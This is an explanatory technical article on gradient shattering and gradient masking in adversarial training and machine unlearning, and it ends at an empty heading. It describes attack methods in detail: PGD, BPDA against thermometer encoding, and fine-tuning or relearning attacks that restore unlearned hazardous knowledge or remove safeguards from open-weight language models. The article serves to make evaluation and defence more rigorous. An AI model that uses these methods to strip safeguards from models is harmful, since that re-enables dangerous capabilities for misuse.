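# Gradient shattering in adversarial training and machine unlearning, and why hyperparameter sweeps are restricted to avoid it

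## Gradients, attacks and sweeps: what the reader needs first

Gradient shattering occurs when a neural network's gradient varies so erratically from one point to the next that following it brings little or no lasting progress. The gradient is the vector that gives the change in the network's error for a small change in each of its inputs or weights. Gradient shattering matters in two areas of AI security research. In adversarial training, developers train a network on attacks against itself so that it will withstand them later. In machine unlearning, they alter a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge, such as hazardous biology, and keeps the rest. Researchers test both largely with attacks that follow gradients. Such an attack can fail because the gradients are useless, even though the weakness or the knowledge remains.

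The risk grows when developers use a hyperparameter sweep, in which they run a method at many settings and keep the one that best withstands the attack. Some settings make the gradients uninformative without fixing the weakness, and a sweep scored by a gradient attack can select them. One remedy is to restrict the sweep, either by excluding such settings or by changing the score.

### Gradient descent

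A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, the weights, which together go by the symbol $\theta$. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. Training is the search for weights that make the average loss low. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and an algorithm named backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a little way downhill:

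$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, x, y)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. In practice, developers compute each gradient on a small random batch of examples and often use an optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients.

A gradient gives the slope only at one point, so the length of the step matters. For a single weight $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}c\theta^2$, where $c$ is the curvature (the rate at which the slope changes), one gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1 - \eta c$. If $c$ is 10, a learning rate of 0.1 reaches the minimum in one step, while a learning rate of 0.3 multiplies the weight by −2, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands twice as far away. The weight diverges when $\eta$ is above $2/c$, so high curvature requires small learning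 rates.

Gradient descent also needs the slope to be similar from one step to the next. Where the slope reverses unpredictably, the second step undoes the first. Smaller steps stop divergence, but they help much less with this problem because descent soon gets stuck in one of many small dips in the loss.

### Attacks on the input

Backpropagation can compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the input as easily as with respect to the weights. An attacker can therefore hold $\theta$ fixed and change the image to raise the loss. The goal is an adversarial example, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines as an input that is close to the original image under some measure of distance and that the network misclassifies. A common measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, which must not exceed $\varepsilon$.

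The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full $\varepsilon$. If the loss were linear in the input, no other change within the cap would raise it more. Goodfellow and his co-authors also explained why such small changes can have a large effect. A linear unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, shifting each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 input values. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the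 value they used in their demonstration on an image classifier, the total changes by about a thousand times the average weight size, though nobody looking at the picture would notice a difference.

Real networks are not linear, and one long step along a slope measured at the start can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and measures the slope afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it their main tool:

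$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes. The projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the set to the nearest point inside it. If the change to each pixel is capped at $\varepsilon$, this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss, which is the same as descent on the negative of the loss. Attackers often restart PGD from random points inside the set in case one run gets stuck. Mądry and colleagues used as many as 100,000 restarts on a single image.

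The same paper states adversarial training as one problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The maximization looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that most increases the loss on an image from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The minimization looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so at each training step developers run an inner attack, typically some steps of PGD, and then take an ordinary descent step on the altered images.

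### Unlearning, and attacks that resume the training

The surest way to make a model ignorant of something is to train it again from scratch without the relevant data, and for a large language model that is rarely affordable. Most unlearning methods start instead from the finished weights and train further on a loss with two parts. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) set out this loss in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, and Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, give it in a form that leaves the choice of forget loss open:

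$$\min_\theta \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\ell_f(y \mid x; \theta)\big]}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda \, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x; \theta)\big]}_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$ contains examples of what the model should forget, and the retain set $\mathcal{D}_r$ contains examples of what it should keep. The retain loss $\ell$ is the usual penalty for predicting text badly. A developer might choose a forget loss $\ell_f$ that rewards the answer "I don't know", or use $-\ell$, which pushes the model to predict the forget set as badly as possible. The loss $-\ell$ has no lower bound, so training can keep lowering it until the model stops producing coherent text. Later methods therefore replaced it with bounded versions.

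The loss weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retain term counts relative to the forget term. Each step follows the forget gradient plus $\lambda$ times the retain gradient. *BLUR* (2025), a paper on optimisation in unlearning, derives the update rules of several methods from this sum. A large $\lambda$ here means cautious unlearning, though some methods put the weight on the forget term instead, so that a large value means more aggressive unlearning.

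Both terms measure the model's behaviour only at its present weights, not after further training. A model that has lost the knowledge can therefore have the same loss as one that would recover it after twenty more training steps.

Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can take those steps. A fine-tuning attack is gradient descent on the weights,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{attack}}(\theta_t),$$

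where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the prediction loss on examples of whatever the safeguard suppressed: harmful requests with compliant answers, say, or texts on the unlearned subject. When the target is unlearned knowledge, the usual word is relearning, and Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, point to a range of work in which a few examples were enough. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training that a safeguard survives.

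PGD can change each pixel only up to a strict limit, whereas a fine-tuning attacker can change billions of weights as far as the budget allows, provided the model remains useful. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for open-weight language models, counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests and largely keeps its general abilities, because a model broken by the attack may comply but be of little use.

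### Sweeps over the defence and sweeps over the attack

Hyperparameters, such as learning rates, loss weights and step counts, are settings that people choose before a run and that training does not adjust. No theory gives good values in advance, so researchers try many values in a sweep. A defence sweep varies the settings of adversarial training or unlearning, and each setting produces a different model. An attack sweep varies the settings of PGD or fine-tuning against one finished model. Both sweeps may include a "learning rate", which means the step length used to train the model in a defence sweep and the step length used to undo the defence in an attack sweep.

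Two papers from November 2026 show how current unlearning research runs defence sweeps. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) varies the learning rate and each method's own weights, widening the ranges until the runs stretch from models that have barely changed to models that reach the target level of forgetting. It then reports the Pareto frontier, the runs that no other run beats on both forgetting and retention. *ShadowBench* (2026) uses a small grid of five learning rates, from $10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, with up to three passes through the data. It discards versions that still produce the target or have collapsed, and keeps the one that assigns the forgotten facts the lowest probability. It computes this score from the predictions of the model as it stands.

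Researchers report the worst outcome of an attack sweep because a real attacker needs only one setting that works. Hossain and colleagues run 40 trials for each fine-tuning attack on each model, with learning rates between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$ and between 16 and 1,024 steps. They keep the most harmful trial among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth.

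They also combine the two sweeps in one experiment. They first sweep a deliberately weakened attack on the undefended model and select its strongest setting. They then sweep the defence against that one setting, including a loss weight between 1 and 20 for a method named Booster. Finally, they sweep the attack again on the best defended models. Without this last stage, the defence would have been tested only against an attack tuned to the undefended model.

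### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that the defense can be broken, since the attacker now has the misclassified image or the recovered knowledge. A gradient attack can fail either because no successful attack is nearby or because one is nearby but the gradient did not lead to it.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this into symbols for image classifiers. The true adversarial risk, $R(\theta)$ here, is the average over images of the highest loss anywhere in the allowed neighbourhood. The measured risk $\hat{R}(\theta, f)$ is the average loss at the points that a particular attack $f$ arrived at. Those points all lie in the neighbourhood, so the measured risk can never exceed the true one. The authors call the gap the model's obscurity to that attack:

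$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = R(\theta) - \hat{R}(\theta, f) \geq 0$$

If a network still classifies 60% of images correctly under PGD, its accuracy against the best possible attack is at most 60% and could be zero. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the evaluation would have found adversarial inputs if the model had any. That question is easier to answer because we can use what we know about the model's design and the attack.

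The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, except that the attacker is limited by a budget of data, steps and computing power instead of a fixed neighbourhood of allowed weights. The claim that "no successful attack is near" is therefore always relative to a given budget. An attack may also fail because the attacker used good gradients badly, with a learning rate ten times too small or too few steps. That is a fault in the attack, and an attack sweep should expose it. The terms that follow describe faults in the gradients that the model supplies.

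### Masking, obfuscation and two senses of "shattered"

Gradient masking is the general term for cases where a model's gradients do not guide an attack, although successful attacks exist. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) used it for defences that build a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by its most similar stored examples and so has no slope for an attack to follow. The paper also explained that such defences protect little, because an attacker can train a smooth substitute to imitate the model, attack the substitute, and use the resulting images against the original model.

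Later definitions of gradient masking are broader. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, includes gradients that are too small, misdirected or too noisy, and notes that defenders may mask gradients without knowing it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines masking geometrically, as a local gradient that does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Goodfellow's list could also cover badly scaled curvature, where a step short enough for the steepest direction is far too short for all the others. This is not shattering, because such gradients can be exact and smooth, and a better optimiser may handle them.

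"Shattered gradients" has meant two things. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) used the phrase for very deep networks whose gradients at different inputs stop resembling one another and come to look like white noise. The gradient is correct wherever it exists, but it doesn't help predict the gradient a short distance away. The paper is about the difficulty of training and involves no attacker.

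A year later, Athalye and colleagues gave the phrase a different meaning. In their usage, a defence shatters gradients when it makes them nonexistent or incorrect, either through numerical instability or through an operation without a usable derivative. Rounding is such an operation, because its output is flat except where it jumps, so the derivative is either zero or undefined. They listed shattered gradients as one kind of obfuscated gradients, alongside stochastic gradients, which come from randomness when the model runs, and exploding or vanishing gradients, which come from very long computations. They used "obfuscated" for defences whose design necessarily masks the gradient, which excludes a network that learns during training to mask its gradients by sending gradient descent the wrong way.

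Both senses of "shattered" count as masking when a successful attack exists but the damaged gradients don't lead to it. The term "gradient shattering" is best kept for the 2017 sense, erratic gradients. The distinction matters to an attacker, who can often get past a rounding step by using a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. But a network whose gradients resemble noise has no single faulty operation to replace.

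## Very deep networks: gradients that resemble noise

By 2017, researchers had largely stopped gradients from shrinking towards zero or growing out of control on their way back through a deep network's layers. They scaled the random starting weights to suit the width of each layer and used batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each neuron's values to mean zero and variance one across a batch. Even with gradients of the right size, plain networks still trained badly at great depth, while residual networks, whose skip connections add the input of each block to its output, trained well. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed that skip connections help by reducing gradient shattering, in which the gradients of very deep networks resemble noise.

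### How depth can break a function into pieces

The networks they studied consist of rectifiers (ReLUs), neurons that output $\rho(z) = \max(0, z)$. For any input, each rectifier is either on and outputs $z$, or off and outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input and its gradient is constant. When a neuron switches, the output becomes a different linear function of the input and the gradient jumps.

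Depth can multiply the pieces. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, proved that adding a function with $k$ pieces to one with $l$ pieces gives at most $k + l$ pieces, while feeding one into the other can give $kl$. His example was the tent map on the interval from 0 to 1,

$$T(x) = 1 - |2x - 1| = \rho\big(2\rho(x) - 4\rho(x - \tfrac{1}{2})\big),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 on the left half and falls back to 0 on the right. If we apply $T$ to its own output, the second copy runs through its whole rise and fall while the first copy rises, and again while it falls, which makes four pieces. Ten copies make 1,024 pieces, each about 0.001 wide, with slopes of +1,024 or −1,024.

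Suppose an attacker at $x = 0.3$ wants to raise the output of the ten-fold map. The output there is 0.8 and the slope is −1,024, so the gradient points left. A step of 0.0001 to the left raises the output to 0.902, as expected from the slope. A step of 0.001 should raise it by 1.024, but instead crosses a peak and lands where the output is 0.176 and the slope is +1,024, so the gradient now points right. Repeated steps much shorter than a linear piece reach the nearest peak, which is enough in the tent map because all its peaks have the same height. In a function with uneven peaks, the nearest one may be far below the highest.

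The tent map is an extreme, hand-built case. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proved that the largest possible number of pieces grows exponentially with depth, and Balduzzi and colleagues pointed to this growth as a source of the jumps in the gradient. Typical networks have far fewer pieces than the maximum. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proved a bound on the average number of pieces that depends on the number of neurons and the input dimension but not on depth, provided the gradients and biases are well behaved. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) reports that the average number along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. When Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on handwritten digits, the number of pieces fell slightly, then recovered,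 and never rose sharply. It stayed low even on tasks that required memorising random data.

A shallow and a deep network with the same number of neurons have roughly the same number of pieces on average, yet their gradients behave very differently, so the number of pieces cannot be the whole explanation.

### From brown noise to white noise

Balduzzi and colleagues built networks with one input, one output and 200 rectifiers in each hidden layer, so that they could study the gradients without the complications of real data. Before training the networks, they computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

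With a single hidden layer, the plot looked like brown noise, the path of a random walk. The reason is simple. In their setup, neuron $i$ switches on when $x$ passes its threshold $b_i$, and from then on it contributes its outgoing weight $w_i$ to the slope:

$$\frac{df}{dx} = \sum_{i:\, x > b_i} w_i$$

As $x$ moves to the right, the sum gains one random weight at a time. Two nearby inputs share nearly all the terms, so their gradients are nearly equal.

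With 24 layers, the plot looked like white noise, in which each value is independent of its neighbours. The researchers computed the autocorrelation, which measures how well the gradient at one input predicts the gradient a given distance away, and averaged it over 20 runs. For a plain 50-layer network, they could not distinguish the autocorrelation from that of white noise. The gradients of a residual network of the same depth kept some structure, and when the researchers also scaled down each block's contribution, the gradients resembled brown noise again.

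They found the same pattern in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. As plain networks went from 2 to 50 layers, the gradients of different photographs stopped forming visible groups, and the average gradient over a batch shrank relative to the spread of the gradients in it. Averaging such gradients is like averaging noise, so the result gives a training step little direction. Momentum methods also work less well, because they reuse past gradients on the assumption that gradients at nearby points are similar.

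### How fast the correlation decays

The proofs treat the random starting weights as the source of chance. If $g_i$ is the derivative of the output with respect to a particular neuron when the network processes input $i$, the correlation between two inputs is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(g_i, g_j)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(g_i)\,\operatorname{Var}(g_j)}}.$$

The derivative is a sum over paths from the neuron to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, but only if every neuron along it is on. In a plain network with $L$ layers of $N$ neurons there are $N^L$ paths. Half the neurons in a layer are on for a typical input, so $(N/2)^L$ paths are active. With the standard starting weights, each path has variance $(2/N)^L$, and the variance of the whole sum is

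$$\left(\frac{N}{2}\right)^L \left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^L = 1.$$

For two typical inputs, only a quarter of the neurons in a layer are on for both. Different paths are uncorrelated, so only the shared ones count towards the covariance:

$$\left(\frac{N}{4}\right)^L \left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^L = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

The correlation is about $10^{-3}$ after ten layers and less than $10^{-7}$ after 24. The same counting gives the rates for residual networks. In the table, $\beta$ scales each block's output before the skip connection adds it to the input.

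| Network with $L$ layers | Variance of the gradient | Correlation between typical inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $1$ | $1/2^L$ |
| Residual, no normalisation | $2^L$ | $(3/4)^L$ |
| Residual, sum scaled by $1/\sqrt{2}$ at each layer | $1$ | $(3/4)^L$ |
| Residual, batch normalisation and factor $\beta$ | $\beta^2(L-1)+1$ | about $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$ at large depth |

For a residual network with 100 layers and batch normalisation, the full formula gives a correlation of 0.7 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and 0.1 when $\beta$ is 1.

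These theorems concern pairs of inputs that activate neurons independently of each other, as if by separate coin flips. Two inputs that are close enough share almost all their active neurons, and their gradients are similar at any depth. The theorems don't give the distance beyond which inputs stop having similar gradients. The evidence for that comes from the grid experiment, where neighbouring inputs were about 0.016 apart. An attack with steps well below that distance might still find usable gradients in such a network.

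### Size and agreement are separate problems

Gradients can lose their correlation without vanishing or exploding. In the plain network in the table, gradients are exactly the right size at every depth but still lose their correlation. Scaling by $1/\sqrt{2}$ stops the gradients of a residual network from exploding, but their correlation still decays as $(3/4)^L$.

The tent map shows the same thing. Its ten-fold version has both problems, since its slopes are huge and keep changing sign. Dividing the output by 1,024 makes the slopes +1 and −1, but the direction still reverses every 0.001. The function $1024x$ is just as steep everywhere, but it is trivial to climb because its slope never changes sign.

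A gradient can also be small and misleading without being erratic. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which reviews methods for explaining predictions, calls this saturation and treats it as a separate failure. The function $1 - e^{-5x}$ rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1, but its slope at 1 is only 0.034, so a method that uses only that slope would rate the input as almost irrelevant. For shattering, the same paper recommends averaging the gradient over random nearby points, which makes the answer less local. Averaging helps if the noise hides a trend, but the tent map has no trend, and its slopes of +1,024 and −1,024 nearly cancel over a window of many pieces.

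### What skip connections and normalisation fix

Skip connections help preserve agreement between gradients because they carry part of the gradient around every block, where no neuron can switch it off. On their own, they only slow the exponential decay of this agreement, from $1/2^L$ to $(3/4)^L$.

Normalisation has opposite effects in plain and residual networks. In a deep plain network without it, many neurons are on for every input or off for every input, and a neuron that is always on acts as a linear unit. Batch normalisation makes most neurons switch on for about half the inputs. This uses the neurons more fully, but it also produces the random on-off pattern that destroys the correlation between gradients. In a residual network, the signal on the skip path grows with each block, while normalisation holds the block's own contribution to a fixed size. Each later block therefore changes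 the total less, and the correlation decays as $1/\sqrt{L}$ instead of exponentially.

Skip connections are not the only remedy. Balduzzi and colleagues also devised a "looks linear" initialisation, which removes shattering at the start of training. Each layer outputs both $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(-x)$, and the next layer starts with mirrored weights $W$ and $-W$:

$$W\rho(x) - W\rho(-x) = Wx$$

The untrained network is thus exactly linear, with the same gradient everywhere, and becomes non-linear once training pushes the two blocks of weights apart. The researchers trained networks of up to 198 layers on CIFAR-10, ten for each setting. Ordinary rectifier networks got steadily worse with depth, and at 198 layers they did worse than a linear model, which classified 40% of the images correctly. Networks with the new initialisation and no skip connections did about as well as residual networks.

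This supports their explanation but does not isolate it, because they combined the mirrored weights with orthogonal ones, which preserve the length of any signal, and gave the comparison networks ordinary random weights. Orthogonal weights also help prevent a loss of rank. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, measured the effective rank of the matrix of derivatives at a single input, which is roughly the number of directions in which the output still responds. This rank falls with every layer in plain networks, but skip connections preserve it, and orthogonal weights are part of the known way to prevent the fall. We therefore can't tell from the 198-layer experiment how much of the improvement came from restoring agreement and how much from restoring rank.

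Balduzzi and colleagues analysed networks only before training. They expected shattering to decrease as training proceeds, and left open the question of how it affects training.

### Modern transformers

Transformers, which underlie current language models, have a skip connection around every block. The original design normalised the signal after each addition (Post-Norm), whereas most current models normalise only the input to each block (Pre-Norm). Everett found that in untrained Pre-Norm networks the skip signal grows with depth, so a block's contribution relative to it falls as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$. In Post-Norm networks the ratio stays constant. Pre-Norm therefore closely resembles the last row of the table, and Post-Norm the row above it. By analogy, gradients should lose their agreement slowly in a Pre-Norm transformer and exponentially fast in a deep Post-Norm one. But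 Everett measured rank in feedforward blocks and did not compare gradients between inputs. The proofs from 2017 also do not cover attention or the smooth activation functions that many transformers use, which let gradients change quickly but not jump.

Direct measurements of shattering in transformers are scarce. *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (2025) repeats the claim that skip connections counter shattering, but only as background. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) attributes the benefit of skip connections in a single-layer transformer to better conditioning, meaning that steepness varies less between directions.

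The closest evidence comes from interpretability research, which tries to find the internal components responsible for a model's behaviour. In activation patching, researchers replace one component's activation with its value from a different prompt and measure how much the output changes. Attribution patching predicts this change with less compute by multiplying the gradient by the difference in activation. The prediction is accurate if the gradient stays roughly the same between the two activations.

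The predictions range from very accurate to useless. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared predicted and true effects on 100 pairs of prompts that require the model to identify the right name. The correlation was 0.979 for the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. For the feedforward layers' outputs, it was 0.195 in GPT-2 Small, 0.551 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.006 in GPT-2 Large, so it did not fall steadily with model size. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a similar split between two robot-control models, with a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in $\pi_{0.5}$.

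Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite the 2017 paper when they describe gradients in large networks as noisy. A failed linear prediction does not prove that the gradient is noisy, because a smooth curve also departs from its tangent. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested for noise by adding a correction for curvature at the starting point, which would help little if the gradient fluctuated like white noise. They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of effects. On a task about comparing numbers, one correction cut the error in the language model Gemma-2-2B from 7.4% to 0.6%. In Llama-3.1-8B, on a task about names, it cut the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and splitting the path into five shorter steps reduced it to 3.5%.

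The correction worked less well in other cases. On factual questions, five steps reduced Llama's error only from 53.2% to 48.7%. On the name task with the small model Pythia-410M, a single correction doubled the error, and five steps brought it slightly below its starting value. The remaining errors could come from erratic gradients or from smooth curvature too complicated for five steps to follow. Overall, the results suggest smooth but substantial curvature in many of the cases tested and give little support to the idea that transformer gradients generally resemble white noise.

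### Gradients with respect to weights

The 2017 experiments differentiate with respect to inputs, while training and fine-tuning attacks use derivatives with respect to weights. The chain rule connects them. For a weight $w_{jk}$ that feeds neuron $k$,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{jk}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial n_k}\,\frac{\partial n_k}{\partial w_{jk}},$$

where $n_k$ is the neuron's output. The first factor is the quantity in the theorems. If it varies like noise from one example to the next, the examples will push the weight in unrelated directions.

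*The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) measured this directly by comparing the weight gradients of pairs of examples in image classifiers at the end of training. The gradients agreed less in deeper networks. Skip connections or batch normalisation alone helped somewhat, and the two together kept disagreement fairly low even in very deep networks. The pattern from 2017 therefore extends to weight gradients and is still present after training, at least in image classifiers.

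Language models also have noisy weight gradients, but unlike shattering, this noise comes from differences between batches at the same weights, and a larger batch averages it away. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) compared the gradients of small batches with the average over a batch of 4,096 and found that the largest components of the noise often far exceeded the signal.

None of this shows how the gradient on a fixed set of examples changes as the weights move, which is what matters most to a fine-tuning attacker. Erratic changes are possible in principle because, with all other weights fixed, the output of a rectifier network is piecewise linear in any single weight, just as it is in the input. A rapid but smooth change would be high curvature rather than shattering. To tell the two apart in a language model, researchers would have to compute the weight gradient on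 the same examples at many closely spaced weight settings, much as Balduzzi and colleagues computed input gradients over a grid of inputs.

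## Nine image-classifier defences from 2018

Depth alone can damage a network's gradients, but many defences against adversarial examples add a part that damages them, such as a rounding step or a random transformation. These defences then appear strong because gradient attacks fail. Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defence papers accepted in 2018 by the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, and examined nine for this problem. The four they left out included two with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed protection only against attackers who cannot see inside the model. The nine made claims about white-box attackers, who know the architecture, the weights and the defence. If a defence uses randomness, such an attacker knows the distribution but not the values drawn.

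Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The table gives each defence's accuracy under attack, without added adversarial training.

| Defence | Problem with the gradients | Images | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered (2018 sense) | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered (2018 sense) | ImageNet | 0% |
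| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | Shattered (2018 sense) | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

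ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, whose classifiers are much easier to defend. The attacks kept to the limits set in each defence's paper. Because these limits differed, the rows are not a ranking. For six of the nine defences, the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or eight of 256 brightness levels. For cascade adversarial training, the maximum was 0.015. For input transformations and Defense-GAN, the limit applied to the overall size of the change.

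### Thermometer encoding and BPDA

Goodfellow and his co-authors had blamed adversarial examples on the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. He later joined Buckman, Roy and Raffel in proposing a defence meant to break that linearity, described in *Thermometer Encoding* (2018). It replaces each pixel value $x$ with a row of $l$ zeros and ones:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad k = 1, \dots, l$$

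With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A value of 0.67 has the same code, so the derivative is zero, as it is for rounding. PGD uses the sign of the derivative to update each pixel, and that sign is also zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point.

The designers knew that ordinary gradient descent would not work on thermometer codes, so they built their own attack, LS-PGA. Under this attack, thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations capped at 0.031. Accuracy rose to 80% when they also used seven-step LS-PGA for adversarial training.

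However, the encoding does not remove the weakness. With ten levels and pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, more than half of the values lie within 0.031 of a threshold. An attacker can push any of these across and flip an entry of the code, but has no way to tell which pixels to push or in which direction.

Athalye and colleagues supplied one with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image forward through the real defended network, including the faulty step $g$. On the backward pass, they replace the derivative of $g$ with that of a smooth function that has similar outputs. They then take an ordinary attack step and repeat. If the output of $g$ is close to its input, the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. For a classifier $f$ behind such a step, this gives

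$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

In other words, the attacker computes the gradient of the undefended classifier at the processed image and applies it to the original one.

Suppose a defence rounds its input to one decimal place, $g(x) = \text{round}(10x)/10$, and the loss is $z^2$ with $z = g(x)$. At $x = 0.53$, $z$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. The true derivative is

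$$\frac{dL}{dx} = 2z \cdot g'(x) = 2(0.5)(0) = 0,$$

whereas BPDA puts 1 in place of $g'(x)$:

$$2(0.5)(1) = 1$$

An attacker who wants a higher loss therefore increases $x$ in steps of 0.01. The loss is unchanged at $x = 0.54$, but by 0.56 the rounded value is 0.6 and the loss has jumped to 0.36.

The forward pass has to use the real step. An attacker who replaced it with the identity in both directions would be attacking $x^2$, which is 0.2916 at $x = 0.54$. If they needed a loss of 0.29, they would stop there, although the real system's loss is still 0.25. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the step in both directions made the attack many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

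For thermometer encoding they used the ramp

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1),$$

which gives the exact code when each entry is rounded up. (Their paper has "floor", but rounding down would turn every entry into 0.) The ramp has slope 1 for every entry that is switched on and slope 0 for the rest. For a pixel at 0.66, the attacker therefore adds up the derivatives of the loss with respect to the first six entries. This is a crude guide, since a brighter pixel would really switch on the seventh entry, which contributes nothing to the sum. Each step is only roughly right, so BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

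The attack reduced accuracy from 50% to 0%, and to 1% when the perturbation cap was cut to 0.015. The version with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that PGD training achieved without any encoding. Its developers had trained it against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, which did not make it robust to a stronger one.

### A detector whose gradient follows the wrong neighbours

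Ma and colleagues studied a statistic named local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). It describes how quickly the distance from an image to its neighbours grows between the nearest neighbour and the $k$-th nearest. The distances come from the network's own activations. If $r_i(x)$ is the distance to the $i$-th neighbour, the estimate is

$$\text{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\log\big(r_k(x)/r_1(x)\big) + \dots + \log\big(r_k(x)/r_k(x)\big)}.$$

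Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) was higher for adversarial images than for normal ones, so a detector could use it to tell them apart. Ma and colleagues also tried to fool the classifier while lowering LID by gradient descent, but this attack never succeeded.

The formula is differentiable, but Athalye and colleagues found that its gradient was a poor guide. The gradient points towards a better position relative to the image's current neighbours, but those neighbours change as the image moves. This is closer to gradient shattering in the 2017 sense than a rounding step is, because the derivative is correct at each point but soon becomes inaccurate as the image moves.

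They attacked the classifier alone, without trying to repair this gradient, and continued until the classifier was highly confident in the wrong class. The detector passed 97% of the resulting images as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images. Ma and colleagues told them that LID had not been intended as a defence, so this result is evidence against using it as one, but not against any claim Ma and colleagues had made.

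### Random resizing and EOT

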